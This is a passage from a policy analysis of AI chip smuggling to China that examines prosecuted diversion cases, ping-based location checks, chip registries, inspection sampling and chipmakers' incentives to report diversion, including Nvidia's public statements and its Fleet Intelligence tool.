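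**Reading the labels** would therefore have shown a full warehouse in both August and December. Supermicro says the deception fooled federal authorities, although the Justice Department describes the December staging only as an attempt. A more careful inspector might have noticed tampering with the stickers, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend looking for. They also recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

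Even a perfect inspection in August would have come about three months after the $510 million of servers left. It could have stopped later orders, and investigators would have learned from it that the earlier servers were gone.

**Asking powered-on chips to prove their identity** would have exposed the copies on the first attempt. The inspector picks a server, has someone switch it on, and sends each chip a fresh challenge to sign with its built-in key. A copy with no working chip cannot sign. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so an ordinary warehouse could not run thousands at once, but the inspector needs only a small random sample. If half the machines were copies, five picks would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). If one in ten were a copy, 22 picks would give a 90 percent chance.

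The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a host who chose them could pass with only a few real ones. The server also has to be off the network during the test, or the inspector has to time the reply. A signature proves which chip replied but not where it is, so a fake server with a network connection could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and return its answer. If the real chip were in Shenzhen and the warehouse in Singapore, forwarding the challenge and answer would add at least 26 milliseconds, whereas a chip in the room would reply almost at once.

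This test also depends on a visit, so it would have produced a result on the same dates as the label check. Without a visit, nobody would have known in spring 2025 that the servers were missing.

**Ping-based location verification** could have given a warning sooner because a trusted server can send challenges every day without anyone traveling. If the customers in China connected the smuggled servers to an outside network, slow replies to challenges from Southeast Asia and fast replies to those from Hong Kong could have shown that the chips had moved. There would have been no replies if the customers kept the servers offline.

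A few chips failing to respond to location checks would prove little, but Company-1 would have had to explain why thousands had never responded while it kept ordering more. If it made its first purchases in mid-2024 and had six months to get the chips running, their first responses would have been overdue around the end of 2024, about four months before the $510 million of servers went to China. If BIS or the seller had refused new orders until the earlier chips responded, those servers might never have left Taiwan.

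The size and length of the scheme make this more plausible than in the Tampa case, where the completed trade took at most four months. They also make excuses harder to believe. Ten thousand eight-chip servers need about 100 megawatts of power, and a buyer that claims to be running them should have an electricity bill for that much power. But the benefit depends on a rule that makes new sales conditional on reports from chips already sold. If missing reports from those chips were only logged, Company-1 could have kept buying.

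It is also unclear how much earlier such a warning would have come than the real investigation. Epoch AI mentions a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, so officials may have been suspicious well before March 2026.

### What insiders could still have hidden

Chip signatures would have made the alleged deception much harder. Copying a label costs almost nothing. Unless the conspirators could extract the keys, they would have had to keep all 80,000 chips near the declared site to produce 80,000 valid signatures there, so they could not have sold those chips in China.

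However, people inside the server maker could have attacked other parts of the system, such as the record of which chips went into which server and who bought it. If Supermicro's sales staff supplied those entries, an insider could have listed the diverted chips as unsold stock or assigned them to a customer nobody planned to inspect. The best protection is to start the registry at the chipmaker. Nvidia knows which chips it delivered to Supermicro, so BIS could ask Supermicro to account for every one of them, and unsold chips can be required to answer challenges like any others.

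Insiders could also have invented reasons why the chips weren't reporting their locations. The false leases allegedly served to show that Company-1 had room for its servers. Insiders could have used similar documents to claim that a data center was behind schedule, or that a customer kept its machines offline for security. An official at BIS might have believed them, at least for a few months, especially with a Supermicro vice president vouching for the buyer.

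Who received the alert would have mattered most. Supermicro's compliance staff already had grounds for suspicion and acted on them, but prosecutors say senior colleagues undid their work. An alert sent only to Supermicro would have given the staff one more reason for a hold, which Liaw and Chang could have tried to lift like the others. They would have had much less influence over an alert sent directly to BIS.

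Smugglers can also get around a hold by ordering through a different company. In late February 2025 the server maker stopped sales to Megaspeed, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the new indictment. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. A location check would still apply to those chips, because it is tied to the hardware rather than the customer. But a rule that blocks buyers whose chips have stopped reporting would not have stopped this order, since a new buyer has no chips that could be overdue. Smugglers would get a new grace period with each new company they found. Limiting how much a first-time buyer can order would reduce what they gain by switching companies.

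### Purchases that never reached a US court

Criminal cases cover only the schemes that somebody found and could charge. *Covert Compute*, a September 2026 C4ADS study by Mishel Kondi, starts from public records instead. It combines Chinese government records, Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

| Pathway | Records and period | Finding |
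|---|---|---|
| Direct purchases by universities and research institutes | Chinese procurement contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Transshipment to Hong Kong and mainland China | Trade data, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million |
| Hidden ownership | Corporate records | Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has owners who may have ties to China |

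The rows measure different things. The $4.6 billion is everything Megaspeed imported, including chips that stayed where they were supposed to. The other two amounts total about $15 million, or 0.6 percent of the sales in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

The university purchases are the most useful addition to the criminal cases because they show the buyers' side of the trade. C4ADS's companion fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), describes buyers in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, bought four A100s from a supplier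 that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

That is the only one of the fact sheet's four examples in which a buyer had awarded a contract for named AI chips. Shanghai Maritime University had only published a tender (an invitation for suppliers to bid) for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. In the other two examples, a Peking University hospital awarded a contract for networking and other data-center equipment, and Minzu University awarded one for a facial-recognition server. A contract is better evidence than a tender, but it doesn't prove delivery.

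It also does not prove smuggling after the controls began. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until October 2022, and it sold A800s there for another year, so a reseller could be offering old stock. A location check could not show whether a chip was smuggled without a record of its original sale.

With such a record, tracking and procurement data would complement each other well. The Chinese contracts identify the final buyer and the last reseller, but not the company that diverted the chip from the legal supply chain. A registry would identify the first buyer. If a university's chip responded to a location check, its signature would link the university to that first buyer, and investigators could trace the chain of resales from both ends. Tracking would add much less on the third pathway because it cannot detect hidden ownership.

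Other researchers have found contracts similar to those in the C4ADS sample. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies involved in buying A100s, H100s and related chips. WireScreen also found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026.

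### What the known cases leave out

All of this evidence comes from people who left a particular kind of trace, such as the contracts that public universities publish. A private Chinese AI company has no reason to publish its contracts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 280,000 chips to China in 2025, or about 140,000 every six months. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in about six months would be one in 2,500 of those.

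Criminal cases are a biased sample too. Prosecutors need evidence, a violation of US law and preferably a defendant they can arrest, so schemes run entirely from abroad are probably underrepresented. Large schemes attract attention, and the two largest make up most of the known total. Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate companies, but prosecutors now link Liaw and Sun to orders for both, so the sample of large schemes is even smaller than it looked.

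The cases are also old by the time anyone can study them. Most investigations take years, according to David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on export enforcement (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The methods in today's indictments date from 2023 to 2025, when smugglers had no location checks to plan around.

This could bias an assessment of tracking in either direction. Tracking could add the most in undiscovered schemes, but the people behind them may be more careful than those who were caught. Someone who avoids incriminating texts and suspicious payments is also more likely to keep a cluster off the outside network, and tracking would then catch fewer of the unknown chips than the known cases suggest.

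How much tracking would add depends on how well it works on the chips that current methods miss. Suppose 100 chips are diverted and current methods find 25, in line with Epoch AI's median assumption, and that tracking would have flagged 20 of those 25, or 80 percent. If it worked equally well on the other 75, it would reveal 60 more chips. If it flagged only 20 percent of them because their owners are more careful, it would reveal 15. The prosecuted cases can help estimate the rate for the known chips, but they can't show which rate applies to the rest.

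BIS could use random checks to estimate how many chips have been smuggled. Suppose it drew 1,000 chips at random from a registry and required each owner to prove possession with a signed and timed reply. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of roughly 1 to 7 percent. If 3 percent of the registered chips were missing, about 30 checks would fail, and the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. Some of those 30 chips would turn out to be broken or lost, and the sample would miss any chip that had never been registered, but the result would not depend on which smugglers had been caught.

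## How likely is a location check or registry to reveal a diverted chip?

Nobody yet uses ping-based checks to enforce export controls, so there are no results from which to calculate a detection rate. An estimate has to be based on how the methods work and on guesses about how many diverted chips they would reach.

### Which methods are good enough?

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's CSET, assessed the methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, it must be precise enough to separate permitted places from forbidden ones, it must be hard for the chip's owner to fake, and the checker must be able to repeat the check.

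CSET considered five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software (such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence) and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from nearby networks, and pings. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria, so a better-protected form of video inspection could still qualify.

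Avellar and Grunewald rated a partly different list in September 2026, limited to mechanisms that regulators or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Meets CSET's criteria? | Effectiveness, per Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, per Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High | Not invasive |
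| Mailing chips in on request | No | High | Relatively invasive |
| Video inspection | No | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Inventory software | No | Not rated | |
| Satellite or network-based positioning | No | Not rated | |
| Tracing export documents | Not assessed | Low | Not invasive |

The clearest disagreement is about mailing chips in. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, which builds on a post from CNAS (2023), BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry. The owner of each chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it by established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

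An owner could cheat by moving the serial number to another chip or sending a replica, and CSET's security objection presumably concerns such tricks. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge them and want embassy staff trained to spot them. Staff could also check the chip's signature, which would expose a swapped serial number. The deadline may not stop a smuggler who still controls the chip, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only about four hours. A reseller who had sold the chip to a stranger in Shenzhen probably couldn't get it back in time.

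### Pings or inspections?

CSET then compared its two qualifying methods, inspections and pings, across more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modeled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

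Pings are cheap because one network of trusted servers can check every chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the high end of the server estimate, checking a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip a year, and each chip sells for more than $30,000.

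Inspections have no such economy of scale. If we assume a visit costs $20,000 in travel and staff time, $12.5 million would pay for 625 visits. For comparison, BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods, according to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

Inspections never outperformed pings in CSET's 10 million scenarios, but running more scenarios can't correct for a bad assumption that they all share. If smugglers kept every chip offline, pings would locate none of them, and inspections would do better by finding a single missing chip. The scenarios must therefore either let pings reach some of the smuggled chips or count missing replies as detections. The measure also treats all detections as equal, although a ping provides only a lead, while an inspector can collect documents and question staff. CSET recommends inspections for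 following up on leads.

Feldgoise says ping-based verification has "serious limitations". In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical analysis from the free-market R Street Institute, Mark Dalton describes several, drawing on the CSET report. Some controlled chips lack the secure enclave, an isolated part of the chip that holds its signing key, and chips can lose their connection. The CSET researchers also recommended signing in firmware as a compromise between ordinary software, which is cheapest but least secure, and dedicated hardware, which is most secure but can't be added to chips already sold.

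Dalton also objects that giving the enclave a path to the network would create a new way to attack the chip and the data on it. The enclave already exists partly to prove the chip's identity to outsiders, so the added risk depends on how engineers build that path. But operators who share this concern may refuse the update or block the traffic, and the scheme would then cover fewer chips.

### The chance that a ping reveals a diverted chip

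The chance that ping-based checks reveal a particular diverted chip is the product of three chances:

P = C × N × M

C is the chance that the scheme covers the chip. N is the chance that a covered chip is at some point powered on and connected to a network that the trusted servers can reach. M is the chance that the check then shows a mismatch with the chip's record.

Whether a location check or registry covers a chip depends first on when the chip was sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the approach as locating each chip at some starting point and monitoring it from then on. Chips that smugglers moved before that starting point, including those already in China, have no trustworthy first location. A firmware update could in principle add older chips to the system, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it.

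The Chip Security Act may also leave gaps. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. (Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but readers can judge the quoted wording for themselves.) The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on controlled chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". At the smuggling rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 280,000 chips could be smuggled in that year. The requirement also doesn't cover sales inside the United States, like those to Janford and Hao Global, so chips sold that way would lack the mechanism unless chipmakers put it in every chip. And pings are only one of about four kinds of mechanism the Department could choose, so some chips might get periodic audits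 instead.

Older chips are another gap in coverage. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary prototype of a location check for the H100, and Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The 400 chips in the Florida case were A100s, an older model than either.

**Connection** is probably the hardest of the three chances to estimate. Smugglers do much of their work while the chips are in crates or warehouses and can't reply. IAPS suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which could mean somebody has moved it. This works for a chip that leaves a data center after running there. In the prosecuted cases, though, the chips apparently went to China without ever running at their declared site, so there would have been no usual reply time for comparison.

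Buyers of smuggled chips will eventually switch them on, but there is no published data on how many smuggled clusters can reach an outside network. IAPS mentions a useful comparison, the registers of phone identity numbers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. A phone is nearly useless until it joins a network, where the operator checks it against the register, but an AI chip can train a model for months without connecting to anything outside the building.

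The result also depends on who starts the check. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS ask exporters or end users to start the pings. A buyer in Shenzhen would not do so, and the only sign of diversion would be a missing reply, which can have many innocent causes. If the chip's firmware contacted the servers automatically, the buyer would have to keep blocking it. Daily checks would have about a 31 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) of getting at least one reply in a year if a cluster's operators let it connect by mistake on one day in a thousand. This is a good reason to require, as CSET does, that a method be repeatable.

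Once a chip replies, the chance of a **mismatch** depends on how close the trusted servers are to the border in question. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometers. If a chip declared in Hanoi were really in Nanning, a Chinese city about 330 kilometers away, a server in Hanoi could detect the move. A reply from Nanning would take at least 3.3 milliseconds, while one from within Hanoi can be much faster. A server in Singapore would have difficulty detecting the move, because the shortest possible reply times from Hanoi and Nanning are 22 and 24 milliseconds, and an indirect route can easily add more than the difference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links might be worth their cost for chips this close to a restricted country.

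M is zero for diversion through hidden ownership. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Owners can also try to deceive the system, for example by manipulating delays, extracting a chip's key or breaking into a trusted server. M falls as more of these attempts succeed.

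The table shows results under three sets of assumptions for chips smuggled to China. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from any study. The last row applies each result to 280,000 chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the scheme (C) | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Powered on and connected (N) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Check shows a mismatch (M) | 60% | 80% | 95% |
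| **Chance of detection (P)** | **2%** | **14%** | **60%** |
| Chips revealed, out of 280,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 168,000 |

All three columns seem defensible today, so the detection rate is very uncertain. In the middle column, a perfect network of servers (M = 100%) would raise the chance of detection only from 14 to 18 percent, whereas doubling the share of chips that connect would raise it to 29 percent. Current methods catch perhaps 25 percent of smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's median assumption. If pings also caught 14 percent of the chips those methods miss, the total would rise to about 36 percent.

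A check can be much more likely to expose a smuggling scheme than to detect any one chip in it. Suppose a smuggler sells chips to ten unrelated customers in China. If the chips are covered, each customer has a 24 percent chance (0.3 × 0.8) of revealing them under the middle assumptions, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or 94 percent. Allowing for the 40 percent chance that the chips are not covered lowers this to 56 percent. With the same allowance, the chance is 14 percent if the smuggler sells everything to one customer with a single cluster. Ping-based checks should therefore work better against resellers with many customers than against a company that buys for itself and keeps its machines offline.

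### How many chips must an inspector check?

An inspection doesn't depend on whether the missing chips are connected, because the inspector is looking for a gap at the declared site. Nor does the inspector have to check every chip. If a share d of a site's registered chips is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − d. The chance that n such chips are all present is (1 − d)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

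1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 random checks will find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). The number of checks needed depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
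|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

Checks can fairly easily miss a small diversion from a large site. If 1 percent of the roughly 80,000 chips that Company-1 bought were diverted, that would be 800 chips worth about $27 million, and 59 checks would have only a 45 percent chance of detecting that any were missing.

The formula also assumes that the inspector can recognize a replica. If 5 percent of the chips are missing but convincing copies replace four-fifths of them, only 1 percent are visibly missing, and the chance that 59 checks will reveal a missing chip again falls from 95 to 45 percent. If copies replace every missing chip, the chance is zero no matter how many labels the inspector reads. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using chip signatures to confirm what the labels show.

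A signature is good evidence only while the key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose instead to recognize each chip by small differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but telling apart a million chips of the same model would be much harder.

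Mailing chips in could replace some visits, but it would add work for data centers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a request for 59 more would more than double the work. Their argument is stronger if the requests are spread thinly across many owners. Requesting 1,000 chips from a registry of one million would affect only 0.1 percent of them. That would help BIS estimate the overall rate of diversion, but a typical owner would receive too few requests to reveal that a small share of its chips were missing.

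Inspectors must also choose the right site. If they visit one site in ten each year, a site with 5 percent of its chips missing has a 9.5 percent chance of discovery that year and a 26 percent chance over three years. Visits have to be a surprise. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment off the site or borrow enough chips to fill the gaps.

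### What can a registry find?

A registry without location checks can reveal only contradictions between records. If two companies register the same serial number, at least one entry is wrong. If a server maker receives 10,000 chips and only 9,000 later appear under a buyer or in unsold stock, 1,000 are unaccounted for. Detecting that shortfall would require registration at manufacture and reporting of transfers, both of which *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* lists among the likely requirements.

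A central registry could also add up claims made to different sellers, which no single seller can do. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a data center with 20 megawatts can run at most 16,000 chips, and fewer once cooling is included. If its tenants had registered a total of 25,000 chips at that address, at least 9,000 would be somewhere else or switched off, even though each tenant's claim might look reasonable alone.

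BIS already requires something similar from a few companies. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centers with "validated end user" status, a standing authorization to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs from other buyers.

But a smuggler who moves a chip and reports nothing creates no contradiction in the registry, so a registry works much better with location checks. The checks also need the registry. If the trusted servers receive replies from 900,000 chips, nobody can tell whether another 100,000 failed to reply unless there is a list of the chips that should. The registry also supplies the declared location to compare with each reply and the serial numbers needed to draw a random sample. IAPS adds that registering every chip's location makes large-scale faking much harder, probably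 too hard for most smugglers without government backing.

A registry could also help detect diversion during shipping and storage if each company that handled a chip had to confirm receiving it. A shipment that the next company never confirmed would stand out before anyone had switched on a chip. This would not help if the receiving company were part of the scheme, as Company-1 allegedly was. Resellers abroad would also have to report, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate.

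In its early years, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to individual declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Chip tracking has the same weakness when it relies on owners to declare their chips. If a chip never entered the registry, inspectors would not ask to see it, and nobody would notice that it had not responded to a location check.

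## Would chipmakers report the diversion they detect?

A location check that reveals a smuggled chip helps BIS only if someone reports the result. The chipmaker would often see it first, because its software would run the check. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, pings would reveal about 40,000 of the 280,000 chips smuggled in a year. If the chipmaker reported half of those, BIS would learn of about 20,000.

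The unreported half would probably skew toward the largest customers, because chipmakers have the most reason to stay quiet about them. A chipmaker loses almost nothing by reporting a company like Janford, which received less than $4 million from China, whereas Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in about three years. Two large customers account for most of the known diversion.

### What does a report cost?

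Suppose a chipmaker learns that a customer's earlier chips are in China just as the customer is about to order another $1 billion worth. If the chipmaker earns 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, reporting the customer would cost it $700 million. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that authorizes the controls, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $2 billion here. On those figures, making the sale without reporting the customer would lose money on average if the chance of the maximum fine is above 35 percent.

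Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. At the same ratio, the fine on the $1 billion order would be about $270 million. That is less than the profit on the order, so it would not be enough to make the chipmaker report the diversion, even if the chipmaker were certain to be fined.

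Besides fining a company, however, BIS can take away its right to export, and individuals who willfully break the rules can go to prison. The lost order may also cost the chipmaker less than $700 million, because when demand for chips exceeds supply, it can sell the same chips to another customer.

Reporting diversion also hurts the chipmaker in ways that don't depend on the customer. It invites questions about why the chipmaker approved the buyer, may contradict what executives have told investors, and gives Congress a reason to tighten the rules. Nvidia has fought hard over those rules. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes how lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. A company that expects new restrictions to cost it billions has a motive to keep even small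 cases quiet.

But the political reaction can be worse if a company says nothing and the diversion comes out anyway. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that by late November 2026, federal investigators were examining whether someone had unlawfully rerouted chips, the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, and members of both parties wanted tighter limits on sales to China.

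### What does the law require?

A seller breaks the export rules if it sells goods knowing that the buyer will divert them. BIS's regulations define "knowledge" to include being aware of a high probability that a violation has happened or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

BIS publishes a list of red flags for sellers. Two closely match the prosecuted cases: a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, such as AI chips for a real-estate company, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that sees a red flag has to look into it, and if it can't find an innocent explanation, it should hold the sale or contact BIS. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

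A location alert would be a red flag too. One slow reply proves little, but a chipmaker with thousands of unexplained mismatches in its own logs would have trouble claiming it didn't know. The regulations also forbid companies to service goods they know were exported illegally, so the chipmaker would have to stop supporting those chips.

Tracking therefore makes ignorance a weaker defense, which gives a chipmaker a reason to resist tracking. The ban on self-blinding probably does little to overcome that resistance. It stops a company from blocking information that would normally reach it, but much less clearly requires the company to build a new tool to collect more.

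Companies also have no general duty to tell BIS about a customer's violation. BIS reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and in 2024 it changed its penalty guidelines to treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. But a company that sees a red flag and turns down the order has usually done what the law requires. It can refuse without telling BIS, and the buyer can then try another seller.

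### What has Nvidia said about smuggling?

In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. He cited the weight of the largest systems, nearly two tons, and said customers police themselves because they want to keep buying from Nvidia.

Some evidence of diversion already existed by then. Singaporean prosecutors had charged three men in February with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. BIS detained about $30 million worth of Nvidia products in New Jersey in the same month as Huang's remark. Nvidia may not have known about the New Jersey operation, which was undercover, but the Singapore case was public.

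Nvidia was still skeptical in December 2025, when it responded to a report in The Information that smugglers set up data centers abroad to pass inspections, then took them apart and shipped the servers to China. Nvidia said that it had seen no proof of this and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip. That same month, according to prosecutors, people in the Supermicro case put serial-number stickers on dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection.

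The pressure grew in the fall of 2026, when US officials reportedly pointed out gaps in Nvidia's customer checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). At the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang said he believed that smuggling was happening, but he did not accept that his earlier statements had been false. Senator Elizabeth Warren said he had "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman reports that Huang answered "It was not a lie" when she challenged him on the claim that Nvidia had found no evidence.

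In his written statement, Huang says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China. That may be true, but under the legal test, a company can have "knowledge" that a customer is diverting chips without believing it, if the company was aware of a high probability of diversion or chose not to look. Neither Huang's statement nor Warren's accusation settles whether Nvidia had such knowledge.

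Nvidia's change of position also suggests that chipmakers may not report diversion voluntarily. Nvidia publicly acknowledged the problem only after indictments, press investigations and a summons to Congress. It may have been telling BIS more in private, but outsiders cannot check.

### What did Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed establish?

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is the best-known test of Nvidia's checks on a large customer. Nvidia inspected its data centers and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang told senators that the inspections had raised concerns because, as Mollman quotes him, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

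The inspectors therefore found that the customer was reluctant, but by Huang's account they did not learn what was in the boxes, whether any chips were missing, or where missing chips might have gone. Huang still says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. But he now concedes that press reports have raised further questions, and he has promised that Nvidia will keep investigating.

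The more serious claims remain unproven, including Epoch AI's estimate of 50,000 missing chips and the allegation that Shuwei Shao hid orders for Megaspeed. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for smuggling.

The server maker in the Supermicro case allegedly stopped selling to Megaspeed in late February 2025, about three months before Nvidia stopped in June. Huang made his "no evidence" remark in Taipei in May. Mollman doesn't date the inspections, so Huang may not have known about the boxes by then. But the server maker apparently already had enough doubts to stop selling. If it had been required to tell BIS why, BIS could have warned the other suppliers in March.

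It is also unclear whether Nvidia told BIS about the boxes in June 2025. Ending the sales stopped Nvidia from supplying more chips to a suspicious buyer, but it did not help find the chips Megaspeed already had.

Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, makes Nvidia's inquiry harder to trust. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Even if the relationship did not affect Nvidia's checks, outsiders may want someone else to repeat them.

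### What can Fleet Intelligence see?

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free tool for companies that run many of its chips. According to Martin, Nvidia advertises that the tool can show a customer all its chips around the world, monitor their health, and use cryptography to verify their integrity. The integrity check could help identify a chip and so expose a dummy server.

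The tool can also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters in 2025 but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia now describes the tool as a way to verify products' location and identity for export compliance.

The customer sees the results, and Nvidia presumably does too, since it runs the tool as a managed service. The government's access is less clear. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits, which suggests officials would see the data when they ask for it. Neither Faisal nor Martin describes a direct feed to BIS.

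Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million. Even if each monitored chip counted as two and a half H100s, the tool would cover only about 1 percent of that total. Its use has also been voluntary so far, and smugglers have no reason to opt in.

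On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. In the same announcement, it promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to apply BIS's new remote-access rule worldwide.

This requirement targets the right kind of customer for detecting large schemes, since CNAS considers a cloud company one of the two most likely covers. It would have applied to Megaspeed. It might also have applied to Company-1, but that company allegedly ordered servers for its own use, so it would have depended on whether Nvidia classed it as a neocloud.

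The Fleet Intelligence requirement would not have covered any of the buyers in the four smaller cases. Janford, ALX and Hao Global were American companies, and none of them rented out chips. The man behind the Thailand order claimed to represent a Thai company, which the requirement would have covered only if Nvidia had treated it as a neocloud. The requirement also doesn't cover resellers, or a Japanese company that orders servers for somebody else. A smuggler can avoid Fleet Intelligence by no longer calling the front company a cloud provider.

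A neocloud could also install the software only on the chips it keeps. Nvidia would then have to compare the number of chips delivered with the number reporting. That would require sales records from the server makers, since many customers never buy directly from Nvidia.

Honest customers may readily accept the tool if it gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers win approval. He also worried that the new rules would slow business with customers who had already passed their checks. If most legitimate neoclouds adopt the tool, the ones that refuse will stand out.

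### What would the Chip Security Act make them report?

The Chip Security Act originally included a fairly strict reporting duty. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required a company with permission to export chips to notify BIS if it got "credible information" that a chip was somewhere unauthorized or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the bill.

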